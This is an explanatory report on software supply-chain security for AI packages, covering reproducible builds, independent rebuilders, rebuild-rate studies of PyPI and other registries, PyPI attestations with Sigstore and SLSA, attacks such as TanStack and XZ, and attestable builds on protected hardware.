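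Rebuilders deliberately use the same compiler as the original build, because a different version would often produce different bytes. Debian's rebuilders use the .buildinfo file to install the same tools. Muto and Suzaki, whose work Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized in its June report, object that rebuilding can therefore reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files a build reads, so that outsiders can check its tools and inputs without repeating the build. Such a record could show that the build used the expected compiler, but detecting a backdoor hidden in that compiler would need a different kind of check.

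Rebuilders can also all start from the same bad source. They would have reproduced the malicious code if they had repeated LiteLLM's altered workflow or built XZ from its release archive, so they need to choose the source themselves.

### What a mismatch leaves open

A mismatch shows that something differed between the two builds, but the cause could be an attack or a forgotten timestamp. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that the difference may be a date, a user name or a folder, and that finding it can take considerable work.

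A mismatch is more worrying when unaltered packages rarely fail to reproduce. If attackers had altered ten of 10,000 packages, and 3% of the unaltered ones didn't reproduce, there would be about 310 mismatches, of which ten were attacks. Few volunteers would investigate all 310. If only ten unaltered packages failed to reproduce, half the mismatches would be attacks, and each would be well worth investigating. This is a good reason to make the last few percent of packages reproducible, even though those packages are probably harmless.

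Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, take the stricter view that nobody is justified in trusting software that does not reproduce, since users cannot tell a harmless difference from a malicious one. That rule is reasonable for a program that has always reproduced before, because the most likely harmless causes of a mismatch are already gone. If people applied it to all software, they would have to refuse most of what they now use.

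### From Bitcoin to whole operating systems

According to a history by Reproducible Builds, developers of the GNU tools had reproducible builds in the early 1990s, and people who suggested them on Debian's mailing lists in 2000 and 2007 got little response.

Bitcoin's developers revived the idea in 2011. An altered copy of the software could steal large sums, and nobody could reverse the payments. The developers also needed to protect themselves because, as a Tor Project presentation explains, users might blame a developer for a malicious release and not believe that someone had hacked the developer's machine. If others can reproduce the release, users don't have to rely on the developer's word. Bitcoin's developers wrote a tool called Gitian that ran each build in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is the same for everyone.

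In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance made attacks on software developers seem much more likely. That year Mike Perry made the Tor Browser, which hides its users' location and identity, build reproducibly. In August Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, led a session at Debian's annual conference that proposed the same for Debian (Lunar, 2013, *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?*). *Reproducible Builds for Debian, a year later* (Bobbio, 2014) reported that 62% of 5,151 source packages gave matching results.

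| Collection | Date | Share reproduced bit for bit |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, 5,151 source packages | August 2014 | 62% |
| Debian's development branch, more than 30,000 packages | 2021 | Over 95% |
| Debian 13 ("trixie"), packages for ordinary PC processors | May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Debian's next release ("forky"), packages for ordinary PC processors | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Nix | 2024 | Up to 93% |
| IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps | June 2026 | 66.7% |

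The Debian figures for 2021 and 2026 measure different things. The 2021 figure comes from the stress test, which checks whether a package's surroundings affect its build. The 2026 figures come from *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about a newer service that rebuilds each package under its recorded conditions and compares the result with the file Debian distributes. Gevers (2026), writing for Debian's release team, acknowledges that some people call the newer test easy, but says it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they install.

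Levsen's figures are lower for Debian 13's security updates, which users are told to install quickly. Only 82.7% of those for ordinary PCs reproduced, although this was a small group, in which 15 source packages failed.

Users can also run a program called debian-repro-status to check how many of the packages on their own computers are reproducible. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages did not reproduce, so 97.35% did. An attacker needs to alter only one package, though, and a change to any of those 60 could go unnoticed.

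Nix reached its rate across more than 80,000 packages. A ten-year study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found that almost all old Nix packages could still be rebuilt because their recipes specify the old environment, but far fewer of the early ones came out identical byte for byte. A fixed environment is evidently not enough, and developers still had to remove dates and other variations one by one. Guix, from the GNU project, works on the same principle, and Bitcoin's developers later replaced Gitian with it.

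Bitcoin Core (the main Bitcoin program) and the Tor Browser have no percentages, since each is a single product. Both were on Levsen's list of participating projects in May 2026. Making a whole distribution reproducible takes much more work. Levsen reports that Debian's contributors have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs over about twelve years and that 262 patches are still waiting.

### Who rebuilds, and who acts on the result

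Méndez Veiga and Hänggi argue in their 2025 paper that high rates of reproducible builds do not protect anyone by themselves. Users benefit only if independent parties rebuild the software and the programs that install it then warn about a mismatch or refuse the file. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi found very few independent rebuilders and knew of no package manager or app store that used the rebuilders' results.

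The number of rebuilders has grown but is still small. Most run rebuilderd, a program that rebuilds a distribution's packages and compares the results with the official files. In May 2026 Levsen counted about five such services for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. He runs one himself and asked his audience to set up more, so they would not have to put all their trust in him. Because these services share the same program, a flaw in rebuilderd could affect them all at once.

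Malka and Engelen describe Lila, a system that lets Nix users spread the work more widely. When a participant's computer finishes building a package, Lila signs a statement of the recipe and the resulting hash and sends it to a shared database. An experimental version had collected more than 150,000 reports by the time of their paper. The database is still on one central server, and whoever controls that server could leave out reports of a mismatch, though they could not easily forge a participant's signature.

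Installers have started to use the results as well. In November 2025 a developer known as kpcyrd released repro-threshold, which works with apt, Debian's standard installer. The user picks some trusted rebuilders and decides how many of them must have reproduced a package before apt may install it (kpcyrd 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*). In 2017 the Linux news site LWN had reported on a speaker who wished for something like this. The user has to assume that the chosen rebuilders won't conspire in numbers large enough to meet the threshold. In a June 2026 demonstration, installation also failed if any of the requested package's dependencies had not been reproduced. The tool's docs.rs page, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, calls it "very experimental". On Android, the Neo Store app can now restrict itself to reproducible apps.

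Few people will ever change such settings, so a rule that the distribution enforces for everyone is likely to protect more of them. Debian has had such a rule since May 9, 2026. New packages normally spend some days in a branch called unstable before they move to testing, the branch that becomes the next release. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the team's software now stops a package from moving if it is new and cannot be reproduced, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is.

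If an attacker took over one of Debian's build machines and altered a package that had always reproduced, the rebuild would not match, and this rule would keep the package in unstable. Users of the next release would be protected without having to rebuild anything or know about reproducible builds. People who run unstable could still install the altered package in the meantime.

The rule does not yet cover everything in testing. Packages that have never reproduced may stay there for now, so an attacker could target one of those. In May, 512 source packages still had a failing build for ordinary PCs. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and the team can ignore results for some types of processor. Levsen said full reproducibility "is a political decision and nothing technical" and suggested that Debian could aim for no unreproducible packages in the main archive by the release after next.

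Users must also trust Debian to apply the rule honestly, unless they consult outside rebuilders themselves. The rule covers only software from Debian. When a Debian user installs an AI package with pip, the wheel comes straight from PyPI, where automated rebuilds matched fewer than one wheel in five.

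## How many of the packages AI software depends on can be rebuilt

Debian can require packages to be reproducible because it builds them itself. Its machines compile the source and record each build, so a rebuilder knows what to repeat. PyPI only receives finished files. Maintainers build wheels on a laptop, on GitHub's machines or anywhere else, and PyPI has no authoritative record of how.

A wheel is verifiable only if an outsider can work out which commit it came from, which tools and libraries the maintainer used, and which commands the maintainer ran. A build can therefore be reproducible without being verifiable. For example, a maintainer might remove every timestamp and random choice, so that the same commit, tools and commands always give the same bytes, but never say which compiler version to use. An outsider who guesses the wrong version gets a different file.

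### Finding the source and the build instructions

*Reproducibility is Not Enough*, a paper from Case Western Reserve and Purdue universities, describes AVP, a program that tries to recover this information automatically from public data. AVP takes the repository's address from the package's registry entry. It reads the commit from the package's provenance attestation, if there is one, or from a small file that most Rust packages include. If it finds neither, it looks for a tag that matches the version number, then for a commit that mentions the version and dates from between a week before the upload and two days after it. If those searches also fail, it takes the latest commit before the upload.

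AVP then reads the project's configuration files to find the build tools, installs them and runs the standard build command for the language. It does not rerun the project's release workflow, because an attacker may have changed it, as happened to LiteLLM.

Even an attestation can lead to the wrong commit. In an example Dietrich describes, the attestation for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing package, named the commit that started the release workflow, but a later commit changed the version number to 1.5.2. A rebuilding tool that relied on the attestation therefore built version 1.5.1. Its developers have since fixed this.

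Professional rebuilders make similar mistakes. Google and Oracle rebuild popular Java packages and distribute the results. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examines 85 releases of 28 packages in which Google's or Oracle's source differed from the developers' by more than comments and formatting. Most of the differences were in code generated during the build. For three packages, the rebuilder had apparently used a different commit. One was Apache Commons Text 1.11.0, whose release tag points to a commit containing changes missing from the published file. Oracle followed the tag, so its copy included code that is not in the official release.

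### How close a match has to be

Because hashes also differ for harmless reasons, the AVP researchers use four levels of equivalence.

| Level | What must be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| L1, byte-identical | Every byte | Nothing |
| L2, content-identical | Every file in the archive | File times, order, permissions and compression |
| L3, code-identical | Everything except listed non-executable content | Documentation, generated package metadata and similar files |
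| L4, behavioural | What the program does | The code itself |

In the earlier example, Alice's and Bob's zip archives differed only in file times and file order, so they would have matched at L2 even before anyone repaired the packing script. The researchers count a package as verified if it reaches L1, L2 or L3. They did not test for L4 because programs that try to prove two pieces of code equivalent can be incomplete or wrong.

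### Results from four registries

The researchers ran AVP on the latest releases, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm (for JavaScript), Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). They report two rates. The completion rate is the share of packages for which AVP produced a file to compare, and the match rate is the share of those files that reached L1, L2 or L3. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempted packages that AVP verified. For packages without provenance, the results were:

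| Registry | Completion rate | Match rate | Verified, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

For PyPI, multiplying 0.491 by the match rate of 0.646 gives 0.317, so fewer than a third of the packages pass, about half what the match rate alone suggests. Even that figure is generous, because the researchers left out packages that link to no public repository, which made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. If these count as failures, the PyPI figure falls to between 18% and 27%. A more thorough rebuilder could do better, and the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds on what is possible.

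The researchers' builds often differed from the maintainer's, but randomness in the builds explains little of this. The researchers built each package twice, and in every registry at least 93% of the pairs were identical byte for byte. They then examined 134 packages that had provenance but were not byte-identical to the maintainer's build, and identified 185 causes. In 47 cases the rebuild had used a different version of a build tool or library. In 38 the project's workflow had edited the source before building it, and in 28 it had generated files that the standard build command does not produce. Only 18 involved timestamps, but AVP had already set the clock to a fixed date where it could.

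A typical case is tidesurf, a Python package that uses Cython to translate Python into C. The maintainer built it with Cython 3.2.3, but the project did not specify an exact version, so AVP installed 3.2.6, which generated different C files. Recording the maintainer's Cython version would have prevented this mismatch.

Rerunning the project's workflow did little to avoid such problems. When the researchers tried it on 210 Rust and JavaScript packages, it improved the result for five. Even among packages that AVP had reproduced without difficulty, about nine in ten failed to build this way. Only one mismatch became an exact match, because the workflow specified a tool version that AVP had guessed wrongly.

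The build tool matters more than a package's size, age or popularity. On PyPI, many wheels built with hatchling matched at L1 or L2. Wheels built with setuptools matched mainly at L3, and those that used its old "setup.py" method rarely matched at all. Wheels with native code did much worse than pure Python wheels.

### Whether provenance makes packages easier to verify

AVP verified about 75% of the PyPI packages that had provenance, compared with 32% of those without it. Projects that publish provenance may simply be better run, which could explain the gap. To check, the researchers rebuilt the same packages while ignoring the provenance and guessing the commit as usual. AVP still verified about 72% of those on PyPI.

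The recorded provenance therefore raised the rebuild rate by 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on Crates.io, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. The other 40 points of the gap on PyPI came from how these projects build and release their software. This comparison suggests that requiring attestations from everyone who publishes to a registry might improve rebuild rates only slightly. An attestation makes the commit easier to find, but it usually leaves out the tool versions that caused the largest group of mismatches.

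### Macaron and OSS Rebuild

Several organizations now rebuild other people's packages as a service. Google's open-source security team announced one such service, OSS Rebuild, in July 2025. According to *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025), the service works out likely build instructions for a published package, runs them and compares the result with the file in the registry. If they match, it publishes a signed attestation that includes the instructions. Where the automation fails, a volunteer can write the instructions by hand. Maintainers don't have to change anything and could even release from a laptop.

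A user can look up a package with OSS Rebuild's command-line program and repeat the rebuild themselves. According to its README, the project covers only the most popular packages. It also does not issue an attestation for any package that contains code missing from the public repository. A missing attestation is therefore hard to interpret, since the package may be malicious, unpopular or just difficult to build.

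Oracle's Macaron also infers build instructions and runs them in a clean environment. Dietrich ran both tools on 10,449 releases of 2,130 popular Python packages. This took about 24 days on one 12-core Apple computer and left 1.8 terabytes of data. All the releases were pure Python, with no native code.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0% of releases) | 5,908 (56.5% of releases) |
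| Wheel was byte-identical to PyPI's | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Source code matched the published wheel | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Wheels were equivalent after normalising | 3,588 (60.2% of those with matching source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with matching source) |

The percentages have different denominators. Out of all 10,449 releases, Macaron reproduced 10.5% exactly and OSS Rebuild 10.8%. Including equivalent wheels raises these shares to 34% and 42%.

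Many of the failures had mundane causes. Macaron could not find the repository for 1,400 releases. OSS Rebuild failed on 343 because the package's name was written differently in two places. For example, it looked for a folder beginning "Pygments", but the wheel had "pygments". OSS Rebuild could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support the tool used to build the wheel. Macaron failed on a later test release of LiteLLM because that release required an exact version of a build tool that was not available. Neither failure shows whether the published files matched their source.

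Rates like these depend heavily on the tool. In the AVP researchers' tests on 600 packages from PyPI, npm and Crates.io, their own program verified 55% and OSS Rebuild verified 26%. Among popular PyPI packages that OSS Rebuild does not already cover, 71% could not be verified by either tool.

### Normalising before comparison

With exact comparison, someone would have to explain each of Macaron's 5,544 mismatches. The AVP researchers took 30 to 60 minutes per package to diagnose mismatches by hand. At that pace, one engineer would need 2,800 to 5,500 hours to explain them all. Normalising reduces the number of mismatches by removing known harmless differences from both files before comparing them.

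Suppose the published wheel of a package says that setuptools 75.6.0 made it, and a rebuilder uses a newer setuptools. The line that names the tool differs, and so does the wheel's RECORD file, which lists the hash of every other file. Dietrich handles such cases with a tool called daleq4py, which works as follows:

1. It converts each wheel into a list of facts, such as the name of the build tool or the hash of a file.
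2. It applies fixed rules to both lists. One rule deletes the build tool's name if the tool is on a trusted list. Another deletes the facts from RECORD, since daleq4py calculates the hashes itself.
3. For Python files, it ignores the original hash and uses one calculated after removing comments and standardizing the layout.
4. It compares the two lists. If anything still differs, the wheels are not equivalent.

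The tool records which rules it applied to which facts, so a person can review the decision. The three extra files in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have remained on only one of the two lists.

Attackers can also use every rule to learn where a change will go unnoticed. For example, a wheel's METADATA file lists the packages that pip must install along with it. An attacker could add a malicious package to that list without touching any code, and a rule that ignored the whole file would hide the attack. The rules in daleq4py keep the list and ignore only differences in details such as capital letters and quotation marks, so the added name would still show up.

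Dietrich argues that the rules remove only information that can't affect behaviour, but that claim depends on careful human review and hasn't been proved by machine. The AVP researchers are more cautious about their own L3 matches, which they treat as evidence that a package corresponds to its source, not as proof that the ignored differences are safe. Their list of permitted differences includes METADATA and generated files called "_version.py". Python runs these generated files when a program imports them, so a comparison that skipped them entirely could miss malicious code. Normalising is still better than ignoring thousands of alarms, provided that the rules are public and narrow. There is no reason to accept less than L1 for a package that already reproduces exactly.

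In a 2026 talk, Suozzo said that OSS Rebuild began monitoring builds as well as repeating them because of the XZ backdoor, which even an exact match did not expose. Its system logs what a build downloads and which files each program reads and writes. The XZ build read files meant for testing although the tests were switched off, and a simple text tool wrote a file of compiled code, which normally only a compiler does. Suozzo admitted that these signs are easier to see in hindsight and that programs running inside Python are still hard to trace.

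### llama.cpp and PyTorch in Debian

Dietrich's results don't cover the packages that do most of the computing in AI. The study began with 12,180 releases and excluded 1,731, from 317 packages, because they contained native code, which neither tool can build. PyTorch is in this group. According to a Red Hat article on AI supply chains (2026), people who install a wheel containing native code can't see which compiler settings its maintainer used.

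The inference engine llama.cpp shows that native AI software can be made reproducible when its source is open. By default, its build used every instruction the builder's processor supported, so different machines produced different programs. In January 2025 the project accepted a fix, *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025), that turns off this default when the builder asks for a reproducible result.

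Debian's llama.cpp package still differed between builds. In *llama.cpp*, Lamb (2025) reported that September that the cause was a manual page. It gave the program's default number of threads as 16 in one build and 12 in the other, because the number was based on how many processor cores the build machine had. Debian's maintainers applied a fix in December and, according to the package's changelog (Debian, 2026), had to extend it in January to cover a second part of the documentation. The program itself had been reproducible all along, according to a note on Debian's *Package* page.

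Debian also had to remove llama.cpp's standard web interface because it could not rebuild that part from source. Its package therefore differs from the program on llama.cpp's download page, so a successful rebuild of Debian's version does not show that the official files match their source.

PyTorch took longer to become reproducible. In *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, Courtès (2021) reported that Guix's build varied and suspected a step that generates code in parallel. By March 2025, Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* test page listed Debian's build of PyTorch 2.6.0 as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Six months later, the same version no longer compiled in Debian's unstable branch because the compiler rejected a call to the Gloo library, according to Debian's *pytorch* (2025) bug report. Changes in surrounding software also stopped some of F-Droid's older, once-reproducible apps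 from building. Debian has since moved to PyTorch 2.12.1.

The reproducible version was Debian's own build, which runs on the main processor and not on NVIDIA cards. It differs from the PyPI wheel that most people install, and nobody appears to have published a byte-for-byte rebuild of that wheel.

### vLLM and rebuilding everything underneath it

Programs with many native dependencies are even harder to rebuild. One example is vLLM, which companies use to serve a model to many users at once. According to Red Hat (2026), building it involves separate builds of PyTorch for each type of accelerator, translating code written for NVIDIA cards to run on AMD cards, and keeping many versions compatible. In one case, a build of xFormers, a library of model components, finished without errors but lacked the code for AMD cards. The mistake was discovered only weeks later, when the program crashed on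 an AMD card.

Builders can also believe that they have compiled everything from source when they have not. Many of the tools a build needs are themselves Python packages. Devasthale (2026) warns that the installers pip, uv and conda quietly download ready-made copies of these tools, even when the user has told pip to compile everything. Malicious code in one of those copies could then affect the finished program.

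Red Hat's tool Fromager builds a package, all its dependencies and all the build tools from source. It saves the dependency graph and the build order. In *Why you should use Fromager to build your Python dependency trees*, Mohanty and Devasthale (2026) present these records as a way to make the process repeatable and auditable.

Fromager builds replacements for the wheels on PyPI, so a successful build does not show whether the public wheels match their source. Red Hat's customers avoid the risk that someone tampered with PyPI's copy, but they now rely on Red Hat's build machines. That is reasonable for a company with a support contract. Red Hat's builds do little for a home user who runs pip, unless someone compares them with PyPI's wheels and publishes the result.

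### What closed GPU libraries rule out

A rebuilder needs NVIDIA's software to build the version of PyTorch that runs on NVIDIA cards, so Debian (2025) put that version in a separate section of its archive for free software that depends on non-free components. That version has also fallen behind the ordinary build. Debian's *pytorch-cuda* page still lists 2.6.0, while its *pytorch* page lists 2.12.1.

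The security company Chainguard builds its own PyTorch wheels and has dealt with the same problem. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* explains that the company compiles NCCL, the NVIDIA library that moves data between graphics cards, because NCCL's source is public. For closed libraries such as cuDNN, which provides routines for neural networks, its scripts make sure customers get the versions Chainguard used.

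Nobody outside NVIDIA can check what source its closed files were built from. A perfect rebuild of a PyTorch wheel could show only that the open code came from the public repository and that the closed files are identical to the ones NVIDIA distributes. If an attacker altered NVIDIA's build the way one altered LiteLLM's, every rebuilder would copy in the same malicious library and report a match.

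NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, can also make open code compile differently each time. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a user compiled one tiny file twice on the same machine and got two different hashes. The file declared a variable in an anonymous namespace, a common C++ way of keeping a name private to one file, and the compiler from CUDA 12.6 included a number in the variable's internal name that changed between compilations. Without the namespace, the hashes matched. Guix's and Debian's developers can fix such a problem in an open tool, but nvcc's users can only rewrite their own code, normalise the names before comparing, or report the bug to NVIDIA, as this user did.

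## Signatures and build provenance: who made a file, where and from what

Outsiders cannot rebuild NVIDIA's closed libraries, and automated tools fail to match most Python wheels to their published source. Users of these files depend on evidence the publisher supplies with the download. The table lists the claim that each common kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What a successful check supports |
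|---|---|
| Published hash | "This file has the same bytes as the file whose hash appears on this page." |
| Signature | "Someone who could use this key or account signed exactly these bytes." |
| Provenance attestation | "According to the signer, this workflow, running on this build service and started from this commit, produced exactly these bytes." |
| Entry in a public log | "This signature was in the log by this time, where anyone could see it." |

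An attacker who can edit a download page can replace both the file and its hash, but can't sign the new file without the project's key. A valid signature doesn't show where a file came from, because the key's holder can sign any file. Build provenance records the source repository and build service, which the user can compare with the expected ones. A public signature log records an impostor's signatures as well as the project's own, so the project can search it for signatures it never made.

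### Signing and checking one Python release

Traditionally, a maintainer signed releases with a private key and had to protect it for years, while users had to find out which key was the right one. PyPI's attestations, introduced in November 2024, avoid long-lived keys. They use Sigstore, a public service that ties each signature to an account or workflow. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that did much of the development, explains that the designers wanted signing to be on by default. Projects get attestations automatically if they publish from GitHub through Trusted Publishing with the standard upload tool (PyPI, 2024).

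The technical documentation from PyPI includes the complete attestation for version 4.0.0 of sampleproject, a demonstration package. The signing took place on November 6, 2024, and works like this:

1. The project's release workflow runs on GitHub's machines and asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which contains the repository, the workflow file, the branch and the commit that started the run.
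2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that GitHub issued the token and that it has not expired. It then returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate for sampleproject was valid for ten minutes, from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 UTC.
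4. The workflow signs a short statement containing the wheel's name and hash. It can then throw the private key away.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature. For sampleproject this happened at 22:37:08.
6. PyPI receives the wheel and the attestation, and checks that the certificate matches the workflow that the project registered as its Trusted Publisher.

An installer or a separate program can repeat the check later. It confirms that the certificate comes from Sigstore and belongs to the expected repository, that the signature matches the statement, and that the hash in the statement matches the downloaded wheel. The certificate has expired by then, so the program uses the time recorded in the log to confirm that the signing happened during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

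ONNX, which maintains a common format for exchanging neural networks, tells users to check its packages by installing the program pypi-attestations and giving it the address of ONNX's repository. Users must already know the correct address, because if they copy one from a fake project page, the check will succeed for the fake project.

The signed statement follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about software. An in-toto statement has a subject (the file and its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the details). PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation, at most one of each per file, according to its *Introduction*. A publish attestation, like the one for sampleproject, records only that a certain workflow published the file. Its predicate is empty because the repository, workflow and commit are already in the certificate. The other kind, SLSA provenance, describes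 the build in its predicate.

### How the log makes tampering visible

Rekor's log is a tree of hashes. It combines the hashes of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root could detect the change. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to calculate the path from that entry to the root. The proof for sampleproject has 12 hashes, although the log had more than 25 million entries.

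Sigstore keeps a second log, which lists the certificates Fulcio issues. If Fulcio gave an attacker a certificate in sampleproject's name, its maintainers could find it there. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* states that an attestation counts as verified only if it comes with proofs from both logs.

A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everybody else. Independent witnesses guard against this by recording the root hashes they receive and comparing them. Somebody at each project also has to check the public log for signatures in the project's name, or a forged one can go unnoticed indefinitely.

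### Whom the user still has to trust

Provenance rules out some attacks that an ordinary signature would allow. An attacker who builds a file on a laptop cannot get GitHub to issue a token for the project's workflow, and an impostor package like the malicious torchtriton would come from the wrong repository. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found provenance attestations on the latest releases of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, though they are more common among active, popular projects.

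Even with a valid attestation, the user must still trust GitHub to issue tokens honestly and run each workflow as written. The user must also trust Fulcio, everyone who can change or start the workflow, and every program the workflow downloads and runs. PyPI's documentation warns that an attestation shows where a package came from but not whether to trust it.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how well a build service protects its provenance. These are the levels of its Build track, according to SLSA's *Build*:

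| Level | Requirement | Intended to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build service is also hardened, so that builds cannot affect each other or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

Version 1.2 of SLSA also has a Source track, which covers how a change got into the repository, for example whether someone reviewed it.

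GitHub's standard attestations reach only L2. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* explains that the signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the build. A malicious build step could therefore take the private key and sign provenance for its own file. It could not change the repository, commit or workflow in the certificate, which Fulcio signed, but it could falsify other details, such as the settings someone chose when starting the workflow. A project can reach L3 by moving the build and signing into a shared workflow that runs on separate machines. The user must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

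### True provenance for a malicious file

On May 11, 2026, in the campaign that also hit Mistral, attackers released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. All of TanStack's malicious files had valid attestations. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers got them:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows ran the proposed code with the privileges of the real repository.
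2. That code put altered files into a cache that the release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files read its identity token from the machine's memory. They used the token to sign and publish malicious packages, without going through the workflow's own publishing step.

The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The only visible oddity was that the packages appeared during two workflow runs that both failed because a test had caught a problem. SLSA suggests that projects set up an alert for this, since the standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

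SLSA also argues that an L3 build service would have stopped the attack by keeping the builds' caches separate and the signing identity out of reach. That is convincing for TanStack, but an L3 service would not have helped LiteLLM in October, because the attacker changed the release instructions and even a perfectly isolated service would have run the new ones.

The commit in the provenance can also mislead, because it shows only what started the run. GitHub puts that commit into the identity token, but the workflow can then switch to a later commit, as freezegun's did, or fetch the source from another repository, as LiteLLM's did. It doesn't even have to build anything. In an issue that woodruffw opened during the design of PyPI's attestations, the developer webknjaz pointed out that the standard upload tool signs whatever the workflow uploads, even a file that the workflow downloaded ready-made.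 Dietrich therefore recommends considering the commit together with the recorded build steps and the published wheel.

### Looking for evidence that has disappeared

A release uploaded with a stolen password or token may lack the attestations that earlier releases had. Ultralytics 8.3.45 lacked them, for example. Users can notice this by comparing releases. Python's lock file, pylock.toml, lists the exact files to install and can also record which repository and workflow published each one. According to snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, reviewers of an update to the lock file should be suspicious if those details disappear or change.

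The JavaScript installer pnpm can make a similar comparison automatically. An optional setting, added in November 2025, blocks a release that has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the setting on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and found that 16 would not install. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

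The setting would have missed most real attacks. Among 1,654 compromised npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier provenance or a trusted publisher to compare with. The setting would also have accepted 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The pnpm setting flagged 17 of those releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence. For most of the 15, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names.

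Checking the full identity on each certificate is stricter, but it produced an alert for 75.8% of the packages that had at least two such signed releases, mainly because many certificates include the version tag, which changes with each release. Ignoring the tag or branch reduced the share to 13.9%.

Refusing every release less than a day old worked better than either comparison. It would have protected users from 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because registries usually removed them within hours. Comparison remains useful for the few that stay available longer.

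### Attestable builds

Ordinary provenance relies on the build service's statement about its own work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on evidence from protected hardware instead. Some processors and cloud servers can run a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, which shields the virtual machine's memory and execution from the rest of the computer, including the operator's software. The hardware can also sign a measurement, a hash of the software that started in that environment.

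An attestable build uses this hardware as follows:

1. A new virtual machine starts in the protected environment from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small supervising program inside the machine opens a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their hash to the supervisor.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the artifact.
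5. The supervisor asks the hardware to sign a document containing the measurement of the image, the hash of the source and the hash of the artifact. The document goes into a public log.

The order of these steps matters because a build can run any code the project contains. The supervisor accepts the source hash only once, before the build starts, so a malicious build script cannot substitute another hash later. The sandbox is needed because the hardware measures the software only at startup. Without the sandbox, the script could alter the supervisor after the measurement and the hardware would still sign.

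The researchers tried the method on 11 programs, including five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. Starting the protected machine took about 42 seconds. After that, all 11 builds took 94 minutes, about 14% longer than the 82 minutes they took on an ordinary server. With a stricter sandbox they took 134 minutes, 62% longer than on the ordinary server. Clang, a large compiler, took 63 minutes instead of 54 and needed no changes to its source or build scripts. The server for the smaller builds cost about $0.34 an hour, before extra storage charges.

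Users of an attestable build must trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have broken the protection of some of this hardware, including AMD's. Hugenroth and colleagues respond that manufacturers usually fix such flaws quickly, and that the signed document includes the version of the processor's built-in software, so users can later reject files built on a vulnerable version. Both measures help only after someone has discovered the flaw. The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud and relied on Amazon's own protective hardware, so its users would have to trust Amazon.

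Independent rebuilding does not require users to trust any particular company. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining it with attestable builds for software that builds reproducibly. Three attestable builders could run the same build on hardware from Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three produce the same bytes, the user is safe as long as at least one of the manufacturers is trustworthy, even without knowing which one. Users could also check what each builder ran, which they usually cannot do with ordinary rebuilders.

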